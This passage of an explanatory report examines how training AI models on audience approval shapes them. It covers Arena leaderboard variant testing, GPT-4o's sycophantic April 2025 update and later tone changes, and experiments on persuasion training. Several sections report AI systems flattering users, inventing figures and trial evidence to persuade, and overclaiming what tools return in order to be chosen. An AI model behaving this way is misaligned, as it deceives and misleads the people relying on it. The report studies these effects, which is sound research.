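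Arena also objected, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the experiment gave no evidence that their true scores differed. However, readers of the leaderboard saw two different ranks, and a company that had submitted both copies could have advertised the higher one.

LMArena responded to the accusation of favoritism by saying that any provider could test as many variants as the platform had capacity for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including vision models, since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the accusation, but providers can benefit from the policy only if they know about it. Singh and colleagues learned that others were testing multiple variants only when they asked LMArena about something else in November 2024.

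Arena denied that the practice was an "unstated policy", pointing out that it had published its rules in March 2024. The LMSYS (2024) version of those rules describes anonymous tests of unreleased models, with private results for the developer. It does not mention testing several variants of one model at the same time, so the complaint still holds on that narrower point. In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may do this.

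The disagreement over data is mostly about which models count as open source. Arena disputed the figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones such as Llama, whose license has more restrictions. Their shares for the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena also confirmed that it shows the best models more often, which makes access to data unequal, but said it does this to improve the experience for visitors.

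Finally, Arena pointed out that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, using an AI judge and no human votes. This is also correct, so the figure is not a gain in Arena score.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every private variant and to limit how many each provider could test at once, for example to three. Arena did neither. Its May 27, 2025 policy explicitly allowed every provider to test multiple variants. If a provider had tested more than 10 in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Arena also agreed to keep a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles while only 47 were officially retired.

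By April 2026 Arena had dropped the threshold of 10 variants. It now marks any score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This is roughly the right way to handle luck, because new votes dilute its effect. If luck adds 13 points to the score of the variant that wins a private test, and that variant then receives as many new votes as it had before, the error shrinks to about 6.5 points on average. It would average zero if Arena discarded the old votes.

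Any company that takes part can still choose the variant that voters like best and keep the other scores private. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with the developers "to help them improve their models", so companies can use voters' preferences for training as well as for selection.

### A scoring rule for extra copies

Fresh votes do not stop a company from gaining an advantage by publicly releasing several near-identical models and leaving them all on the leaderboard. Hays and colleagues show that this works under Arena's current scoring, even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Each copy receives its own votes, which gives the company another chance to come first. If ten companies have equally good models, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies of its model, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

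Hays and colleagues estimated the effect in practice by treating Arena's scores from January 1, 2026 as the true ones and simulating new votes. In the simulations, some models moved up seven or more places when their developer added a single copy. The gains were larger in categories with few votes per pair of models, such as coding.

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, which requires each company to rank its own models. Arena would then cap each model's score at the lowest score of any model the company ranked above it. Suppose a company submits two copies of a model and ranks A above B. If A scores 1450 and B scores 1460, B's score drops to 1450. If A scores 1460 and B scores 1450, both scores stand. Either way, the company's best score is the one A earned, so the second copy doesn't give it another chance at a lucky high score. The protection is approximate, because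 an extra copy also changes which opponents the other models face, but they prove that any remaining advantage shrinks as votes accumulate.

The rule depends on companies ranking their models accurately. A company might rank a weaker open-weight model first to protect its chance of leading the open-weight leaderboard, or it might not know which of its models is better. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the cap only where the models' confidence intervals overlap, so that a wrong ranking can't override clear evidence from votes. Private testing would also help companies rank their models correctly.

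The rule would not have affected the experimental Maverick much, because Meta entered only one version on the public leaderboard and that version's advantage came mainly from tuning. A scoring rule can discount copies that score well by luck, but a model that is actually better at pleasing voters will keep its rank.

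## GPT-4o and training on users' choices

Meta tuned one version of Maverick for Arena's voters and released a different one. OpenAI went further with GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, by training the model people used on its users' choices. Those choices are private, and the training did not depend on people sharing outputs with one another, so the case is not evidence about virality.

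OpenAI has explained part of what happened in its posts. Other details come from current and former employees who spoke to newspapers anonymously, and the most serious claims about harm to users are allegations in lawsuits.

### From a click to a reward

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies to the same message and asks which is better. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that ChatGPT ran millions of these comparisons a day and that OpenAI turned the results into a training signal. People involved in the training said the company called this LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

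One of them described training a language model "to copy the users" and then using it in the training algorithm to "max out the score". This is an ordinary reward model trained on users' choices instead of paid labelers'. OpenAI has not published the formula or the score's weight.

Users know what they meant by their questions, and they far outnumber the labelers any company could hire. But they have no written guidelines for choosing between replies. A user who wants encouragement for a bad plan can pick the reply that gives it, whereas a labeler instructed to check the plan would have a reason not to.

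According to people who worked on GPT-4o, prerelease versions trained heavily on these signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. When the company put an anonymous version on Arena, it did far better than expected. The model also raised the number of daily ChatGPT users, as measured on internal dashboards. One person who worked on it called the increase "a 'wow' bump" but gave no figure.

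The internal scores reportedly stayed about the same, so these versions are no evidence that training on user choices damaged reasoning. They may have become better at things the tests did not cover, such as working out what a vague request meant, so charm may not explain why users preferred them. The increase in daily use is harder to dismiss than a win in a side-by-side comparison because people had to come back to produce it, though it doesn't show why they did.

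One public document supports the insiders' account. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a GPT-4o update that, according to experiments and qualitative feedback, ChatGPT users "tend to prefer". The company released the update because people liked it. It wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the new replies differed but did not yet know how to measure and describe such changes in detail.

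Schechner and colleagues report that GPT-4o's popularity led engineers to keep training on users' choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying too much on those choices could make the model unsafe.

### The April 2025 update

By spring 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. It began rolling out the last one on April 24 and finished the next day. That update made ChatGPT so sycophantic, meaning so ready to tell users what they wanted to hear, that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

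In its post-mortem, OpenAI lists several changes in that update, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a user describes a bad business idea. The primary reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a weight of w and the primary reward has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

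candid = 0.8 − 0.3w, flattering = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The candid reply scores higher as long as w is below one third. At w = 0.25 it still leads by 0.05, so training would continue to favor it. Now suppose a second change, perhaps to memory, adds 0.06 to the flattering reply's score. That change alone would not have put the flattering reply ahead either, because the candid reply started with a lead of 0.2. Together the two changes put the flattering reply ahead by 0.01, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more common.

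OpenAI checked the update in three main ways besides its safety tests. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new model and compare their behavior with other users', people seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked with the model, and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off.

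The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. It measured thumbs clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, which, much like the new reward, reflected whether users liked the answer. If users enjoy flattery, training on their approval increases it, and the more flattering model then scores better on a test of their approval.

### How the winning version was chosen

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously. Its article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a selection process that the post-mortem only outlines. Engineers made many versions of the April update, then tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety with users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally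 as HH, and were more likely to return the next day.

This is best-of-N selection, with the final version chosen by users' approval and return visits. It could have favored a sycophantic version even if nobody had added thumbs clicks to the training. The selection fits the idea of a hidden target better than the thumbs reward does, because the rule for choosing a version favored flattery even though no one wanted it.

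The two accounts differ over how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be accurate if the concern never reached the formal review. They agree that OpenAI went with favorable numbers despite its experts' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

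Many users complained as soon as the update came out. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Test users had approved of the update, but the public could still ridicule it because praise that is pleasant in one's own conversation can look absurd in someone else's. In this case, public attention helped correct a mistake that private feedback had encouraged.

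Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI also changed its launch process. It added sycophancy tests and said that problems of personality, reliability or deception could now block a release even when A/B results looked good. It planned to offer an optional early-testing phase, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, and the most important is the commitment to put qualitative warnings ahead of favorable metrics. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps that commitment, because they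 rarely learn about blocked releases.

### The version that came back

The rollback restored a March version called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoyingly sycophantic. OpenAI still kept GG as the default because it didn't want to lose the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

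In lawsuits, families of users who died by suicide or became delusional accuse OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o. The company faced five wrongful-death suits by late November 2025, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. But HH was available for only a few days, and people had already begun sending Altman strange accounts of their conversations in March. If GPT-4o contributed to these crises, the April thumbs reward can explain few of them. The earlier training on users' choices is a more plausible contributor, but so are ChatGPT's memory feature and its safeguards, which OpenAI admitted could weaken in long conversations.

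The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases warrant investigation, but without a comparison group they can't show how many people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI says the causal role of chatbots is still unsettled.

### GPT-5 and the complaints about its tone

For its next main model, OpenAI turned sycophancy itself into a training signal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used that score in post-training. The results were:

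| Measure of sycophancy | GPT-4o | GPT-5's fast chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on fixed test prompts | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| Prevalence in early use, free users | baseline | 69% lower |
| Prevalence in early use, paying users | baseline | 75% lower |

This comparison used the latest version of GPT-4o, from well after the rollback, so its score is further evidence that withdrawing HH had not solved the problem. If the same automated grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores, GPT-5's improvement might be partly specific to that grader. Still, a drop this large in real conversations suggests that companies can reduce sycophancy considerably once they measure it.

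Users did not necessarily like a less agreeable model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5*, published on August 7, 2025, described the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human".

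*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that OpenAI restored the old model for paying users within days. On August 15, OpenAI also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". In a post reproduced in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, it promised small touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. That is possible, since a friendly reply can still include a warning that the user's plan will fail.

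The protest was about more than tone. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, Altman said that suddenly removing models people "depended on in their workflows was a mistake". Some users would have objected to losing a familiar tool whatever its personality. Complaints from a vocal group changed the product in little more than a week, but people who post on Reddit are not a random sample of ChatGPT's users, so the episode can't show that most users preferred the warmer model.

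### The "code red" memo

Three days before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It added that the company also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are a reasonable measure for most products but a less reassuring one for a chatbot that some people use compulsively. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappiness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse, but a return visit counts as a success in either case.

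In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the Times he had written that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model was not connecting with users. A memo attached to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Altman declared a "code red" on Monday, December 1, two weeks after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on Arena. In a memo, he delayed other work, including the Sora video generator. Schechner and colleagues report that his top priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", and that he wrote, as an example, "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". They also report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now benefit from it.

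OpenAI executives confirmed the declaration but played it down. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus," Fortune (2025) reported. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had made such declarations before. Neither remark concerns the sentence about user signals, so its wording rests on the Journal's reporting.

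If the Journal quoted it correctly, the sentence is unusually direct evidence. It presents first place on Arena as something OpenAI should achieve by making better use of ChatGPT's private feedback. GPT-4o had already given OpenAI reason to expect that. Zuckerberg had described the opposite experience at Meta, where tuning for Arena did not produce the best product. Both accounts can be true. In both Arena and ChatGPT's comparisons, people choose between two replies, so training on one may well help with the other, but neither test measures everything that brings people back to a product.

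The memo shows what OpenAI's chief executive wanted, but it isn't evidence of what engineers did afterwards. OpenAI replied that it carefully balances user feedback "with expert review, multiple safety systems, and extensive testing", and could therefore make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. It also said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores partly support this reply, but they predate the memo, and OpenAI has not published the weights it gives user feedback and other training signals, which would show how the balance changed afterwards.

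### Adjusting the tone

OpenAI argued in its posts after the rollback that no single personality could suit hundreds of millions of people. It launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities and later added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from the old model's supporters had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4o left ordinary ChatGPT accounts on February 13, 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, but the share must have been higher among those who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

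Settings let people choose a friendly tone without imposing it on everyone else. But a model still needs a default tone, and OpenAI kept changing it. It made GPT-5.2's fast version more conversational in January 2026 and more "measured and grounded" in February. In March it reduced teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3's replies. OpenAI did not say where these phrases came from, so their resemblance to the hooks that websites use to get clicks doesn't establish that training on engagement produced them.

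In a less noticed change in January, OpenAI shortened the time its GPT-5.2 reasoning model spent on a question at the standard and light settings because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". This is closer to the concern about quality that users can't see, because they feel a delay immediately but may not notice when less reasoning produces a wrong answer. OpenAI said it was looking for the best balance between speed and quality, and people could still choose longer thinking. It published no accuracy figures for the change, so it is unknown whether answers got worse. Scale AI's users had preferred answers that took longer to load, which suggests that preferences about speed depend on the context.

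### How a style reward spread goblins

One of the optional personalities unexpectedly affected the rest of ChatGPT. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that the model's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since its launch and its use of "gremlin" 52%. The company traced the cause only after a larger increase in GPT-5.4 the following spring, and published its findings in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

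The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. When researchers compared training outputs for the same task, the reward for the Nerdy style favored those with creature words over those without in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The personality's instructions to use playful language therefore may not fully explain the habit.

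OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without them. The company concluded that the habit had transferred, and described how it could then reinforce itself. Training rewards a playful answer that happens to mention a goblin, so the model produces more such answers. Some of them become examples for a later round of training, and the next model learns the word from them.

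OpenAI designed this reward for a style and didn't learn it from users' clicks, so it isn't evidence that users like goblins. It is relevant to the claim that a company can confine a crowd-pleasing trait to the people who ask for it, because a reward for one optional personality changed the answers given to people who had never selected it. The same could happen with a reward for warmth, and the effect would be harder to find, because engineers can count uses of the word "goblin" but can't count a slightly greater willingness to agree.

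OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

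## An experiment that trained models for audience approval

OpenAI changed several things at once in its GPT-4o updates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from training on users' choices. A cleaner test would train a model only to win approval and compare its output before and after. El and Zou ran such a test on two small open models in *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025). Both models became more popular with a simulated audience, and most measures of false or harmful content also rose.

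The audience chose between two texts at a time, so the experiment is closest to blind voting. In the social media task, simulated users only picked the post they would "like" and did not share any posts, so the results do not measure virality.

### How the training worked

The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. They wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

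OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience. For each choice, it received a short biography of a character, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* or a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*, and instructions to stay in character. It then read two texts and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

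The experiment used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes competing versions of a text, the audience picks a winner, and the model learns to imitate it. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what audience members thought of the versions. If a simulated customer complains that a pitch never mentions what a phone case is made of, the model can learn that customers care about materials, which would be hard to infer from the choice of winner alone.

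GPT-4o then checked the outputs by answering a yes-or-no question about each one. Some of these questions are much narrower than their labels:

- "Disinformation" means that a text contains a number that is missing from its source. A false accusation without a number doesn't count.
- "Populism" means charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", whether or not the speech is accurate.
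- "Misrepresentation" means that a pitch recommends, justifies or minimizes conduct that would probably be unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. This is an odd wording, since the concern is that the pitch itself deceives.
- "Unsafe encouragement" means promoting dangerous or illegal acts.

El and Zou checked 20 outputs per question by hand. GPT-4o's answers mostly matched theirs, but it missed several cases of unsafe encouragement.

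### Approval gained and accuracy lost

The table shows the results of text feedback with the biographical audience. Approval is how often the audience chose the trained model over its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%. The other rows give the percentage of outputs that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: approval | +0.5 | +5.9 |
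| Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: approval | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populism | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: approval | +7.5 | +2.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten harm measures rose, but two results don't fit a simple exchange of honesty for popularity. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of unsupported numbers, the only one of the ten measures to fall, dropped by more than a quarter. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose, although the pitches gained hardly any approval.

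The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. Llama gained 6.3 points with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from training with text feedback, which gained 5.9 points. The election figures even mix models. The 4.9% gain in vote share is Llama's, whereas the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from a run in which Qwen gained only 2.4 points. The mixing doesn't consistently exaggerate the harm, but these pairs don't show how much harm accompanied a given gain. Only the social media figures in the summary (7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more unsafe encouragement) describe a single model and method.

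### What an increase of 188.6% means

A relative increase divides the change by the starting rate, so a small starting rate can make a modest change look enormous. Qwen's rate of unsupported numbers in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%:

(4.79 − 1.66)/1.66 = 1.886, or 188.6%.

Qwen's 188.6% increase in posts with invented numbers amounts to about 31 extra posts per thousand. Populist language in its campaign speeches rose by only 11.9%, from 26.69% to 29.87%, which is about 32 extra speeches per thousand. The two changes affected almost the same share of outputs, even though the first percentage increase is about sixteen times the second. Even after the increase, Qwen invented numbers less often than Llama did with or without training.

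Low rates are also sensitive to chance. The 14.0% rise in Llama's misrepresentation is an average over three runs, with rates of 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% before training and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after it. Two of the runs did not change, and the rise comes mostly from one unusually low baseline, so it is very weak evidence that training had an effect. The evidence for Qwen's increase on social media is much stronger, because its three baseline runs all fell between 1.5% and 1.8% and its three trained runs between 4.6% and 4.9%.

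Even that result depends on the baseline. In the experiment with the demographic audience, untrained Qwen had a rate of 2.70% instead of 1.66%, although its instructions contained nothing about the audience in either case. Training again brought the rate to 4.79%, but this was now a 77% increase. With this audience, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average (by 19% and 18%), while unsafe encouragement fell slightly and election disinformation hardly changed. El and Zou conclude that the effect depends on the audience and the measure.

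### From "at least 78" to 80

One of the news articles reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. Before training, the model wrote that the explosion had injured many and gave no figures. After rejection fine-tuning, it correctly reported at least 78 dead and 180 injured. The model trained with text feedback wrote that the bomb had killed 80 and injured 180. The figure 80 does not appear in the article, so the post counts as disinformation.

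The article gave only a minimum, so the true toll could have been 80, but the model had no basis for saying so. Readers can't detect the change without opening the article, and the model's figure looks just as precise as the article's.

The example also suggests that the rate might rise simply because a model that learns to be specific has more chances to make mistakes. El and Zou don't report how many posts contained numbers, so it is unclear whether training made the model more likely to get each figure wrong or only led it to use more figures. In their sales example, one kind of training added "high-quality materials" to a pitch for a watch case and the other added "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentioned silicone. Specific details are useful to a buyer if they are true, but the simulated customers had no way to reward only the true ones.

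### Human buyers and the instruction to be truthful

To find out whether the gains depended on the simulated audience, El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to people recruited online. After excluding two people who failed attention checks, they had 925 choices from 38 participants, covering 49 products. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch 520 times, or 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% rate among simulated customers.

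The statistical test somewhat overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although the same people and products recur. More importantly, participants only chose which of two pitches was more likely to make them buy. The study confirms that the training made pitches more appealing, but it didn't test whether people preferred the pitches with false claims or would have noticed those claims.

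All three writing tasks instructed the model to stay true to the source, both before and after training. The instruction did not prevent the increases, probably because nothing in the training checked whether a winning text had followed it. When a pitch with an invented detail won, the model learned to imitate the detail along with the rest. El and Zou did not run the experiment without the instruction, so it may still have reduced the number of false claims.

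### Is approval to blame?

The experiment compares trained models with untrained ones, which leaves open whether choosing the audience's favorites caused the harm. Any further training on promotional writing might make a model less careful, however the examples were chosen. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) trained models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and on the same amount of text from Reddit. Truthfulness fell by a similar amount in both cases, even though no audience had selected the models' outputs. A control model trained on randomly chosen pitches, speeches and posts would show whether the selection mattered.

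A simulated audience may also reward the wrong things. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used 2,892 pairs of news headlines that a website had tested on real readers. When asked which headline it would click, Qwen3-8B agreed with the readers 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, while Claude Opus 5.5 agreed 72.1% of the time. Training Qwen3-8B on actual clicks raised its agreement to 86.5%. Without that training, it favored headlines phrased as questions, even though that phrasing lowered clicks. Jung and An didn't test GPT-4o-mini. El and Zou's human buyers agreed with their simulated ones about sales, but the election and social media results had no such check.

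Training on votes from real people had more mixed results. For *KARMA* (2026), Scott and Roberts trained a reward model on Reddit scores and used it to train six models with up to 8 billion parameters. When the training prompts came from ordinary chats, all six did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, but toxicity and sycophancy fell in five of them. When the prompts came from Reddit, three did worse on TruthfulQA and three did better, although Scott and Roberts write in their summary that factuality fell in every condition. Public approval evidently carries some useful information about manners, and its effect on truthfulness varies even among small models.

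### Stronger training and larger models

None of these 2026 studies repeats El and Zou's experiment exactly, but the closest one found a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince a simulated juror. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for making the juror more confident that the defendant was guilty.

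The 4-billion-parameter model raised a stubborn juror's belief from 10% to about 59% before training and to 96% after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Low base rates can't explain an increase that large, and the fixed evidence made inventions easier to identify than in an open-ended sales pitch. The trained models also became worse at recognizing their own inventions as false, so some of the fabrication may have been confusion rather than deliberate deception.

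Larger commercial models don't need special training to overclaim, but they differ greatly in how much they exaggerate. In *Toolflation* (2026), Tang, Bai and colleagues asked five production models to write descriptions for real data tools. The only stated goal was to be selected more often by AI buyers, who saw the descriptions but not the tools' output. All five models came to advertise data that the tools usually failed to return. Four exaggerated only mildly, and buyers completed about as many tasks as before. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made 4.7 claims per Amazon tool that its own evidence contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the others. With Gemini's descriptions, the buyers' success rate on Amazon tasks fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the rate for choosing at random.

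When Tang and colleagues added one sentence asking sellers to claim only what their tools returned, Gemini exaggerated only mildly. This does not necessarily contradict El and Zou's result, because Tang and colleagues did no training, so no reward counteracted the instruction. When Wei and colleagues told their models which tactics were unacceptable, the models used those tactics 6% to 14% less at first, but the benefit faded as training for persuasion continued.

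### Rewarding honesty as well

Adding a penalty to the reward had a longer-lasting effect. When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each manipulative or false tactic, the models used 55% to 57% fewer of them. But their persuasiveness also improved less. The shift in the juror's belief grew by about 27%, whereas without the penalty it grew by roughly 75% in one model and more than doubled in the other. Fine-tuning the models first on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini improved both results. However, a single model played the juror, identified the bad tactics and supplied the penalties, so the prosecutors may partly have learned which tactics that model fails to detect.

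*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) reports a similar compromise for headlines. Its method steers a model toward engaging language and away from clickbait, and the rewritten headlines stayed closer to the article than those written for engagement alone. The reported gains are in "engagement salience", not clicks from readers.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, faced this choice in a product with hundreds of millions of daily users. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's system for writing phone notifications that get people to open videos. The team found that reinforcement learning on clicks could lead a model to invent content, because celebrity names and specific numbers attract many clicks. Kuaishou held off on that method and instead fine-tunes the model on past notifications, giving more weight to those with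 higher click rates and excluding those after which many viewers soon stopped watching. A reward model based on real clicks then chooses among the drafts. Clicks on the replaced notifications still rose 14%. The paper gives no error rates for either method, so it is unclear whether the one Kuaishou chose keeps the notifications accurate.

### From sales pitches to a general assistant

El and Zou's models had one reward and wrote short persuasive texts. A general assistant also learns from problems with checkable answers and from rewards for accuracy and safety, and its users often ask for things that have to work. The penalty experiment suggests that such additional rewards can remove much of the harm if they are strong enough. OpenAI's were too weak when it added thumbs-up clicks to GPT-4o's training. The experiment makes it plausible that audience approval can damage accuracy in a large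 assistant, but its percentages don't measure how large that damage would be.

The experiment applies more directly to businesses that fine-tune a small model to write their advertising. Each of El and Zou's training runs took one or two hours on a single graphics processor. When they tried the same training on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed training for sales and social media likes.

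## The pelican test and one-shot coding demos

Researchers can analyze records of votes and clicks, but a shared picture usually leaves little more than a view count. The best-documented of the widely shared AI tests is drawing a pelican on a bicycle. In October 2024, the software developer Simon Willison gave 16 language models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle".

SVG is a picture format written as code. One line can specify a circle's center, radius and color, so a model that only writes text can still draw. In *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024), Willison asked models for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. He explained that he liked pelicans and was fairly sure no such file existed for models to have seen in training. The first results were poor. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew a bicycle made of two circles joined by a triangle, ridden by a grey oval with a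 banana-shaped beak.

### From a joke to launch videos

Willison has repeated the test for most major releases since then, and AI companies have noticed. In May 2025, he spotted an animated pelican that appeared briefly in Google's I/O keynote. When Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, its announcement promoted the model's SVG animation. Jeff Dean, the Gemini lead, also posted a video of a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe driving a tiny car. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) praised the video for showing what the new model could do that older ones couldn't.

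Willison's collection, *161 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, has later examples. A pelican in a red neckerchief appears in OpenAI's September 2026 video introducing GPT-6 Astra to developers. In November, Google CEO Sundar Pichai shared a 3D game, made by Gemini 4 Carbon, in which the player explores Google's campus as a pelican on a company bicycle. Both companies clearly know about the test and use it in marketing, but that doesn't show that they train for it.

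The test spreads easily because anyone can see at a glance, without knowing how to program, that a bird's feet miss the pedals. Mistakes on simple tasks spread for a similar reason. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test of such mistakes that started from widely shared posts about them. The Google researchers kept only questions that met three "virality criteria": they had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. The researchers didn't measure how often people shared each question, so the criteria are an informed guess about what spreads.

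### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (July 2026), Dylan Castillo tested the suspicion that companies train their models for this drawing. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models drew each of the 48 combinations three times, producing 1,008 drawings. Three of the models were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) and four were American (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

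Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action each from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings. Pelicans came sixth among the eight animals and bicycles fifth among the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

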